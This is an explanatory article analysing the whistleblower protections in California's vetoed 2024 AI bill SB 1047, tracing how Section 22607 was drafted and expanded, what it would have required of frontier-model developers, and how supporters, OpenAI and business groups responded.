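# The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 1047 and the 2024 debate over them

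## What was SB 1047, and why did it include protections for whistleblowers?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organization. (In the California legislature, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it.) The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He then convened a working group to develop a different framework for such models, according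 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

The bill applied to developers of "covered models". LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces the enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor. Until 2027, that text defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. These were high thresholds for 2024. In their June analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that computing power.

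The main duties were in Section 22603. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for managing the risk of catastrophe that set out the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It then had to follow the plan, assess the model before release, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The enrolled bill lists four kinds of critical harm:

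- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a crime if a person did the same
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Developers would write these plans and run these tests themselves, and only the Attorney General could sue over a violation of the safety duties. At a hearing on July 2, Wiener told members that the Attorney General lacked the capacity to sue everyone and would act only in the most extreme cases (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). The Attorney General would therefore depend heavily on people inside the companies to learn that a test never happened or that managers ignored its result.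 This is probably the simplest explanation for why a bill about testing had a whistleblower section, Section 22607, from the start, though it does not explain why the section later grew to cover dangers that broke no rule.

### The gap in existing law

California already had a general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers all industries. It forbids employers to fire, demote or otherwise punish employees for giving a government agency, or a person with authority over them, information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of the law. An employee who turns out to be mistaken still meets that standard if the same grounds would have led a reasonable person to the same belief. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the law that California enacted in 2025, describes Section 1102.5 as covering a wide range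 of violations but as narrower than the equivalent laws in some other states, including New York.

Section 1102.5 covered reports of a "violation", which limited its use to AI workers. Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced models, and the large laboratories' testing commitments to the White House and at international summits were voluntary. An engineer who warned the Attorney General that a forthcoming model could help someone build a biological weapon could not count on Section 1102.5 for protection if releasing the model broke no law.

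An alleged breach of OpenAI's own safety rules raised the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit the company in 2024, said he had seen the breach in 2022, when Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He made the allegation in The Markup's August 2024 article *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, and said that SB 1047 would either have prevented the episode or led an employee to report it promptly.

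He was partly right about the mechanism. Section 22603 required developers to implement their protocols as written, so a company that broke its own plan would have broken state law, and ordinary whistleblower law would then have applied. But that duty covered only models above the threshold. If the leading models of mid-2024 were at about a tenth of the threshold, a model from 2022 was almost certainly below it. To report the India episode under SB 1047, an employee would have needed a right to report dangerous models of any size, and grounds to think that this one posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or something comparable. Nothing in The Markup's account indicates a danger on that scale.

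After earlier disputes at technology companies, California passed the Silenced No More Act, which lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The law did not give the same right to workers who were worried about what an AI model might do.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, while the bill was still in the Senate, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose stock options they had already earned, worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI also broke up an internal safety group around this time. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong later said the company had removed the non-disparagement terms for departing employees. Another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said company policy protected employees' right to raise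 issues, including with government agencies.

In early June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". (The National Law Review dates it June 4; the Assembly committee's analysis says June 2.) They described risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction, and argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with independent organizations that had the expertise to judge them. They also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who took concerns outside the company after internal processes had failed.

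The letter's signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they deal with lawbreaking, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were "not yet regulated". This is the gap in the Labor Code described above, as people who worked in the industry saw it. But the letter was addressed to companies, and an employer's promise is weaker than a statute because the company can withdraw it or new management can read it differently.

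In July, a group of former OpenAI employees urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, which forbid sharing confidential information, whether or not it is critical of the company. OpenAI had earlier dropped its non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism even when it reveals no secret, but that did not settle the complaint about the non-disclosure agreements. The Markup reports that the agreements allegedly violated President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That is an odd basis for a complaint to a securities regulator, and the article mentions no securities rule.

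The Vox report and the open letter came out just early enough that they could have influenced the Assembly's decision in June to seek stronger protections, but the complaint came too late.

### How Section 22607 grew

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) already contained the whistleblower section, Section 22607, when Wiener introduced the bill in February. That was three months before the Vox report, so the section was not a response to the news about OpenAI.

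That first version was short. A developer could not prevent an employee from disclosing information to the Attorney General, or retaliate for the disclosure, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the information showed noncompliance with Section 22603. The developer had to clearly notify everyone working on covered models of these rights. The Attorney General could publish a complaint, or a summary of one, after concluding that doing so would serve the public interest.

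Nearly every line of the February text's whistleblower provisions relied on the Labor Code. The bans on gagging employees and retaliating against them both began "pursuant to" Section 1102.5, and employees had to seek relief through the Labor Code's existing procedures. Since noncompliance with Section 22603 would have violated state law anyway, it is hard to think of an employee whom the February text would have protected and Section 1102.5 would not. The text mostly added the notice and the power to publish. This made sense as a way to help enforce the bill's own rules, but it did nothing for employees with concerns outside those rules.

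The whistleblower section seems to have passed through the Senate without substantive change, although the Senate amended the bill five times between March 20 and May 16. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes protection only for reports to the Attorney General about noncompliance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the section in almost the same words on June 18.

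The wording of the whistleblower section stayed roughly the same, but the rules that an employee could report a developer for breaking changed. In the February version, a developer could avoid most of the duties in Section 22603 by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities in a model. By June this had become a "limited duty exemption", and the Privacy Committee's amendments abolished it. Every developer of a covered model then needed a protocol, so there were more requirements a developer could violate. But the bill also came to cover fewer models. The February definition had no minimum cost and included models that performed about as well as one trained above the computing threshold. The version before the committee in June applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to large fine-tunes of them.

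The June 18 hearing was the turning point for the whistleblower provisions. Committee staff opened their analysis with three paragraphs of the Right to Warn letter and wrote that the bill sought to strengthen the "weak obligations" the signatories had complained about. They also listed promises from Wiener, including "Expanding whistleblower protections in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee," but proposed no new whistleblower language that day. The committee passed the bill 8–0, according to FastDemocracy's legislative history.

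The Judiciary Committee heard the bill two weeks later, and nobody mentioned whistleblowers. Members and witnesses argued over liability, open-source models, competition from China and what the governor might do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, came closest when he cited the exodus of safety staff from OpenAI as a reason not to rely on voluntary commitments. The committee voted 9–1 to pass the bill "as amended", and the new text appeared on July 3. Any bargaining over Section 22607 presumably took place between offices before the hearing.

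The Markup's article is a good guide to what the July text added. It came out a few days before August 19, when the legislature next amended the bill, so it must describe the July version. By then, employees could report to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces workplace law, as well as to the Attorney General. The protections also covered the developer's contractors. Employees could report any AI model capable of causing critical harm, whereas earlier drafts had protected only reports of noncompliance. The enrolled bill states explicitly that this protection applies even if the employer has broken no law. Because The Markup paraphrases the bill, its article doesn't show whether some smaller parts of the final section date from July or August.

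Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democratic Assemblymember who chaired the Privacy Committee, told The Markup that she had helped to add these protections because people in the industry reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for July 2 shows that she also sat on that committee, so she had a vote at both stages. In a written statement, she said that workers had to be able to report "dangerous practices" without risking punishment. She added that the government should not limit its protections to the known risks of advanced AI, since these systems might cause harms that nobody could yet predict.

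Her second argument better supports the legislature's change. If lawmakers cannot list the dangers in advance, they cannot write a rule against each one, and a right to report only broken rules will not cover the dangers they failed to foresee. The argument about muzzling supports the change less well. Section 22607 protected disclosures to state officials, and the February text already barred developers from preventing such disclosures about noncompliance. The OpenAI terms that had caused the outcry restricted public criticism of the company, and neither the February nor the July version of the section would have helped a former employee who wanted to speak to a newspaper.

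## What would the provisions have required?

The final version of Section 22607, in the California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have limited what a company could do to people who took a warning to the state. It would also have required developers to set up an internal system for receiving warnings and to tell their staff about it.

### Who had to obey the section, and whom it protected

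The bans would have applied to developers of covered models and to their contractors and subcontractors. A company that trained only smaller models would have had no duties under Section 22607, even if one of those models was dangerous, and this would have excluded most of the industry. In late January 2026, more than a year after the veto, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have passed the threshold of 10^26 training operations, and SB 1047 also had a cost test.

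The provisions would have protected more than paid employees. They took their basic definition of "employee" from Section 1132.4 of the Labor Code, which covers anyone who works for wages or a salary under a contract of employment. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1132.4* (2023) shows that this definition comes from a chapter on professional strikebreakers. Section 22607 added corporate officers. It also added contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess, manage or address the risk of critical harm from covered models.

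AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws), according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Section 1102.5 does not protect contractors. Under SB 1047, an unpaid biologist who advised a laboratory on weapons risks could have taken evidence of those risks to the Attorney General. A freelancer who labeled training data and found the same evidence might not have been covered, because the job did not involve critical harm.

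It is less clear whether the provisions would have covered former employees. The Markup wrote that the bill would protect "employees like Kokotajlo", but he had already left OpenAI. The borrowed definition is in the present tense, and Section 22607 does not mention former staff. A court could have read the ban on enforcing "terms and conditions of employment" to cover agreements that outlast the job. That reading seems sensible, since people who want to talk have often already left, but the drafters could easily have made it explicit.

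### What an employee could report, and to whom

Section 22607 would have protected only reports made to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Section 1102.5 also protects reports to other government agencies, to managers and to colleagues with the power to investigate. Section 22607 would not have protected an engineer who took a concern about biological weapons to the FBI.

The bill would have forbidden a company to prevent an employee from giving information to the two state officials, "including through terms and conditions of employment or seeking to enforce" them. The reference to enforcement matters because most confidentiality agreements forbid disclosure to anyone, without mentioning regulators. A company could have kept such an agreement, but it could not have used it to threaten or sue an employee over a report to the Attorney General.

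Section 22607 also banned retaliation "for disclosing information" to either official. Section 1102.5 goes a little further and forbids employers to punish someone they believe "may disclose" information. If a company had fired an engineer after learning she had an appointment with the Attorney General, it could have argued that she had not yet disclosed anything. Her lawyer would presumably have answered that the company fired her to prevent the disclosure.

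To be protected, an employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclosed indicated either noncompliance with Section 22603 or an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Noncompliance covered more than skipped tests. Section 22603 also required developers to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut it down promptly
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
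- send the Attorney General an annual compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior
- report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it

An employee could therefore have reported that the company was hiding the theft of a model, or that an executive had signed a statement about tests that never took place.

Employees would have had the right to report danger from any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model". They could have done so even if no rule had been broken, and whether or not their employer had built the model. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), legislative staff thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, but "not unthinkable" that a model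 trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for covered models, would one day be able to.

The extension of the right to smaller models has a drafting flaw, because the bill defines critical harm as harm "caused or materially enabled by a covered model" or by a derivative of one. Read literally, this means that a smaller model that is not a derivative can never cause critical harm, so the extension has almost no effect. A court would probably have rejected that reading, since lawmakers plainly wrote the extension on purpose and the act required courts to construe it liberally. But an employer could still have argued for it when contesting a whistleblower's claim.

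The harm would also have had to be very large, though the bill gives no number for "mass casualties". The bill excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An employee who feared that a model would help criminals defraud pensioners would have had no protection on this ground unless the losses could reach roughly $500 million.

The Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the front of the bill, describes the right to report danger more narrowly than the bill's text does. It refers to a belief that "the covered model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and leaves out smaller models and lawful conduct. The digest comes before the enacting clause and is not part of the law, although California courts sometimes consult digests when a statute is ambiguous. It misled at least one specialist. Broad-Cavanagh's *Governor Newsom Vetoes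 SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, repeats the digest's wording as if it were the rule.

The last ban on the list has little to do with whistleblowers. It would have barred a developer from making false or materially misleading statements about its safety and security protocol that violated California's competition statutes or any other state law. Because the clause covered only statements that were already illegal, it would mainly have let the Attorney General sue over them under SB 1047 as well.

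### The internal channel, the notice and published complaints

Developers had to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The standard for using it was good faith, meaning an honest belief, which is easier to meet than reasonable cause. The employee had to believe that the information indicated one of these:

- a violation of Section 22603 or any other law
- a false or materially misleading statement about the safety and security protocol
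- a failure to "disclose known risks to employees" (it is unclear whether this means risks that employees face or risks that the company should tell them about)

The developer would have had to update the person at least once a month on its investigation and any action it had taken, so it would have needed a way to reply to people who reported anonymously. It would have had to keep reports and responses for at least seven years and share them at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except those whose conduct was in question. The quarterly requirement was probably the most useful part of the channel, because a middle manager could not have legally kept a complaint from them. Contractors' employees who worked on covered models could also have used the channel.

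But Section 22607 banned retaliation only for reports to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. Its clause on contractors would have given their employees the same "protections against retaliation" that the developer's own employees have when they report internally, yet the section gave the developer's employees no such protections. The Institute for Law & AI found a milder form of this problem in California's 2025 law, under which an employee who uses the internal channel in good faith but without reasonable cause has no retaliation claim. Under SB 1047, even an employee who reported internally with reasonable cause would have had to rely on Section 1102.5, which the bill left intact and which requires a suspected violation of law.

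The internal channel also would not have covered reports about a model that is dangerous but breaks no rule, unless the company was hiding the risk. An employee worried about such a model would have had stronger rights by going straight to the state than by telling the company first. The drafters are unlikely to have wanted this. Most companies, and probably most engineers, would rather try to fix such a problem internally.

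Developers also had to give clear notice of these rights to everyone working on covered models or their derivatives. The bill presumed that a developer had complied if it kept a notice posted in every workplace, gave new employees an equivalent notice and periodically reminded remote workers. It also presumed compliance if the developer instead sent every employee a written notice at least once a year and collected acknowledgments. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* (2024), a summary by another whistleblower law firm, presents the poster and the annual notice as though both were required.

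Under the enrolled bill, either the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could publish complaints in the public interest or send them to the governor. Before publishing a complaint, the official had to redact anything confidential or exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act, along with anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The official did not have to redact copies sent to the governor.

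The employee could not have blocked publication, and the section did not expressly require officials to remove the employee's name, though the Public Records Act might have led them to do so. The section also did not require either official to investigate. California's existing whistleblower hotline has a clearer rule on identity. The Attorney General must keep the caller's name confidential during the initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). But the hotline is for possible violations of law or of a company's fiduciary duties, so a call about a lawful but dangerous model might not have qualified.

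### Penalties and court orders

The fixed penalty for retaliation would have been small. If a violation of Section 22607 also violated the Labor Code, the Attorney General could have sued for the penalty in Section 1102.5(f), which is at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). For a company that had spent $100 million on computing power for one model, $10,000 is 0.01 percent of that spending. The Institute for Law & AI calls the penalty "meagre". The Labor Code awards it to the employee who suffered the retaliation, but SB 1047 would have sent penalties collected by the Attorney General to a state enforcement fund, so the employee might not have received the money.

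The link to the Labor Code also did not cover the reports that Section 22607 newly protected, those about a dangerous model when nobody suspected a violation of the law. A company that fired someone for such a report would have violated Section 22607 but not Section 1102.5, and no fixed penalty would have applied.

SB 1047's much larger penalty was aimed mainly at unsafe development and release. The Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The penalty would have applied only to violations in 2026 or later that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Releasing a model that then helped someone attack a power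 grid could qualify, but firing the engineer who had warned about it normally would not. Because the penalty covered any violation of the act, the Attorney General might have argued that the company caused the harm by silencing her, but that would have been difficult to prove.

A court order would have helped most whistleblowers more than a fine. An employee could have asked for a temporary or preliminary injunction, such as an order giving her job back while the dispute continued. The bill borrowed this procedure from the Labor Code. *Labor Code section 1102.61*, as published by Public.Law, lets an employee petition the superior court in any county where the alleged violation occurred or where the person accused of it lives or does business. Under the next section, reproduced by FindLaw, the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred,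 and it must consider the chilling effect on other employees.

This test favors employees. Before California changed it in 2017, they had to show that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, as Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017) explains. That is hard to show when the main loss is wages, which an employer can repay later.

The injunction clause appears to contain a drafting mistake. It allows relief for a violation of "this subdivision", but that subdivision contains only the injunction clause, so there is nothing in it to violate. The drafters must have meant the bans in the subdivision before it.

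An injunction of this kind is also temporary, and Section 22607 did not expressly let employees sue for damages. The Attorney General could have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees, but might have decided not to sue. An employee who had reported a suspected violation could have sued under the Labor Code. An employee who had reported a danger but no suspected violation might have tried California's common-law claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. Broad-Cavanagh notes that such claims often depend on whether a statute prohibits what the employer did, and Section 22607, which banned retaliation, could arguably have been that statute.

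### An example: alarming results on an unreleased model

Suppose SB 1047 is in force and an engineer works for a company that has just trained a covered model for slightly more than $100 million. Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to share test results with outsiders. Three weeks before the planned release, she finds that the model gives novices workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, including steps she cannot find in public sources. The company has followed its safety and security protocol so far. Her manager thinks the tests are misleading and keeps the release date.

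If she sent the results to the Attorney General, Section 22607 would protect her because she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even though the company has broken no law. The company could not use the confidentiality agreement to stop her or to sue her afterwards. If it fired her for the report, she could ask a court for an injunction. She would still be protected if experts later discovered an error that made the instructions unworkable, because her belief was reasonable when she made the report.

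The company would probably not owe the $10,000 penalty for firing her, because she reported a danger rather than a violation. If it then released the model despite an unreasonable risk, it would violate Section 22603. If the release also posed an imminent threat to the public, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of a little over $10 million for the release, but none of that money would go to her.

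She might prefer to report internally. If she honestly believes that the company is violating Section 22603, for example by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards, she can use the anonymous channel. But the company has a month to send her an update and up to a quarter to inform the directors, so the model, which is due for release in three weeks, could be public before she hears anything.

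If the company works out who she is and fires her for the internal report, Section 22607 does not forbid the firing, but Section 1102.5 might. It covers suspected violations that employees report "either internally or to government or law enforcement agencies", in the words of the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* In that case, a nightclub fired a worker who had complained to the owner about wages the club already owed her. The engineer, by contrast, is worried mostly about a release that has not happened, and the company would answer that there is no violation yet. Her position would be much stronger if her manager had also skipped a test that the protocol required.

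If she gave the results to a journalist, Section 22607 would not protect her, and Section 1102.5 does not list the press among its recipients. Unless some other law helped her, the company could fire her and sue her for breaking the agreement, even if the danger was real. The only way to reach the public under Section 22607 was to file a complaint with state officials and hope that the Attorney General would publish it with the hazardous details removed. If she filed a complaint and also leaked the results, the company could lawfully punish her for the leak but not for the complaint, and a court would have to decide which one had led to her firing.

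## Who supported the provisions, who opposed them, and who said nothing?

Most people who took a public position on SB 1047 addressed the bill as a whole. Few wrote about Section 22607, and nearly all who did supported it. The main exception was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which asked Wiener in July to narrow the section along with much else in the bill.

Some people supported the whistleblower provisions but opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Wiener on August 7 as the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill's requirements, and she urged the legislature to put the bill aside. But she also wrote in the letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that she supported "the whistleblower protection provisions".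 She gave no reason and did not discuss the details.

### Supporters

On the day Lofgren wrote, four professors sent state leaders a letter supporting the bill. They were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists who have won the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley; and Lawrence Lessig, who teaches law at Harvard. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that they "strongly endorse" the bill's "robust whistleblower protections". They thought employees' accounts of "reckless" development showed that these protections were needed.

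"Robust" overstated the provisions, at least in the final text, which set a small fixed penalty for retaliation. "Reckless" was probably a reference to Kokotajlo. The Markup reported that he had told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI that surpasses human intelligence.

Kokotajlo was the best-known advocate of the whistleblower provisions. He told The Markup that they were among his reasons for supporting the bill. OpenAI responded to his comments, including the claim about the India deployment, by pointing to its whistleblower policy. The article includes no specific answer about India.

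He returned to the subject on August 22, when he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) argued that a developer's employees will be the first to know when it does something seriously unsafe, so silencing them puts everyone at risk. They praised the bill for protecting people who tell the Attorney General that a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They did not mention reports of broken rules, which the bill's whistleblower section had covered from the start.

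Much of the letter lists reasons to distrust OpenAI, including the exit agreements, a security breach, the departure of prominent safety researchers, and the deployment in India of a model that Saunders and Kokotajlo identified as GPT-4. They also wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security practices. This item is the closest to Section 22607 because it is the only one about punishment for a warning, but the section would have helped the colleague only if the warning had gone to one of the two state officials.

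Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but said this was only because "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". This is a reasonable argument for passing a law early, but it weakens Kokotajlo's claim about India because it implies that GPT-4 was not truly dangerous.

In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) argued that companies opposed SB 1047 because it would have made them keep their promises to follow safety protocols. He wrote that the bill would do this through outside auditors and protection for employees who show that a company is not following its protocol. There is some evidence that audits were a reason for opposition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained to Wiener that audits would be a heavy burden for startups. It raised seven main objections over 14 pages, and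 none of them was about whistleblowers.

The bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, gave the whistleblower provisions little attention on the day of the veto. Their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), includes a statement from each sponsor, and none mentions whistleblowers. It also lists unions among the bill's supporters, including the SEIU and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but doesn't explain why they supported it. The release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, mentions the protections in one sentence of its background notes. Press releases from a single day are weak evidence about a campaign that lasted months. A letter from ParentsTogether Action (2024), a family advocacy group,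 gave the provisions more prominence, listing whistleblower protection as one of three reasons for Newsom to sign the bill.

### The employees' statement

In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. Section 22607 was meant to protect these people, but the sentences Axios quoted from their statement are about testing. The signatories believed that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. The article mentions whistleblower protections only in Axios' own description of the bill.

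Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signatories. They included Kokotajlo, Saunders, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co cites, found that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind.

These 37 people publicly contradicted their employers, which took some courage. But signing a political statement doesn't require revealing confidential information. Section 22607 covered the harder case of an employee who gives the state information the company wants to keep secret, and the statement is weak evidence of what its signatories thought about that.

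### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in an August 21 letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them, and that states competing for the few available experts would spread that expertise more thinly. He also feared that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California. He thought states should deal with narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

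Kwon wrote nothing about whistleblowers. He said OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", but his only example was the bill's focus on safe development. He also quoted Lofgren's letter with approval and left out her support for the whistleblower provisions.

Kwon's federal argument applies poorly to Section 22607. California already regulated how employers treat whistleblowers, through Section 1102.5, and nobody regarded that as a threat to national security. Saunders and Kokotajlo also objected that the federal efforts and proposals OpenAI cited "don't protect whistleblowers". If they were right, OpenAI was asking California to leave whistleblower protection to federal measures that did not provide it. Kwon did not argue that an employee with evidence about biological weapons should take it to a federal agency with cleared staff rather than to the state's Labor Commissioner,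 which would have been a serious objection to the section.

When The Markup asked OpenAI about the whistleblower provisions, the company again pointed to its own policy, which it said protects the right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". As written, the policy covers more agencies than Section 22607 did. But OpenAI could change the policy, and this reply did not address whether the law should require such protection.

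The other large companies were quieter still. The Markup found that they had "said little" about the whistleblower protections, including in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers. They may have written something about the protections, but the article does not quote it. Google declined to comment on the provisions. Meta declined to make Kevin McKinley, who led its work on California policy, available for an interview.

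Google and Meta said much more about the rest of the bill. Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complaining of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Sherman wrote in June, before the July amendments widened Section 22607.

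### Business and open-source groups

The California Chamber of Commerce led the main business coalition against the bill. Its first letter, dated March 26, contained most of the arguments that opponents used for the next six months. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, signed and published the letter.

One objection was that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. In an August 23 notice to Assembly members, the coalition compared this to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would put their engine in a dangerous car (California Chamber of Commerce, *Vote “No” on SB 1047*, 2024). Lessig replied that the bill created no liability merely because someone misused a model, and required only reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks. By then his reading was closer to the bill's text, since reasonable care is not a guarantee. But the coalition also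 asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe, and no court had yet answered that. The Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association added that there were no standards for measuring such risks (SIIA, 2024).

Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress and the R Street Institute, made a broader version of this argument in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), another trade association. They wanted the state to punish people who misused AI rather than regulate its development. They also called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical".

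The requirement that developers be able to shut down their models worried people who built products on them. Lofgren thought no entrepreneur would rely on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that hackers could exploit the shutdown mechanism. Lessig answered that the requirement covered only models a developer controlled, and compared it to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid.

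The coalition also objected to the bill's incident-reporting requirement. The March version would have counted "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model acting on its own as a safety incident. The coalition said that the bill did not define "unsafe" and that a developer who had released a model openly could not monitor everything users did with it (CCIA).

Opponents also objected to the cost of compliance. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) argued that it would weigh most heavily on startups, whose small teams have little time for anything except the product. Supporters responded that very few startups would ever train a $100 million model. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this because several of its own AI companies had already raised more than that. Engine (2024), which represents startups, was more concerned about an indirect effect, fearing that large developers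 would release fewer open models for startups to build on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made a similar point about small businesses and said that the bill duplicated federal work.

Open-source developers had the same fear. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote that a developer could not vouch for every use of an open model, just as the maker of a word processor could not promise that nobody would type a ransom note with it. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, told Newsom that the bill would make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter with 228 signatories, predicted that the bill would stifle open-source development and investment. The signatories included Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was also Meta's chief AI scientist, and Lukasz Kaiser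 of OpenAI, so staff of the large laboratories were on both sides.

The word "whistleblower" does not appear in any of these groups' letters. It is also missing from an earlier letter by Chamber of Progress (2024) and from the business coalition's last appeal to Newsom, on September 6, in which the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organizations asked for a veto.

### Why silence was not approval

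Some of these business groups may have had no problem with Section 22607, but their letters do not establish that.

The bill's opponents were asking lawmakers to reject all of it, including the whistleblower protections. The California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that no amendment could repair the bill, and a group that believes this has little reason to discuss individual sections. Opponents also had reason to focus first on the largest penalties. For a covered model, the penalty for a first violation of the safety duties could be a thousand times the fixed penalty for retaliating against one employee.

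Public relations probably mattered too. A company that attacked whistleblower protections in the summer of 2024, soon after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, would have invited questions about its own contracts. If it disliked the section, it could have told Wiener's office privately. This is a guess, and the letters contain no direct evidence for it.

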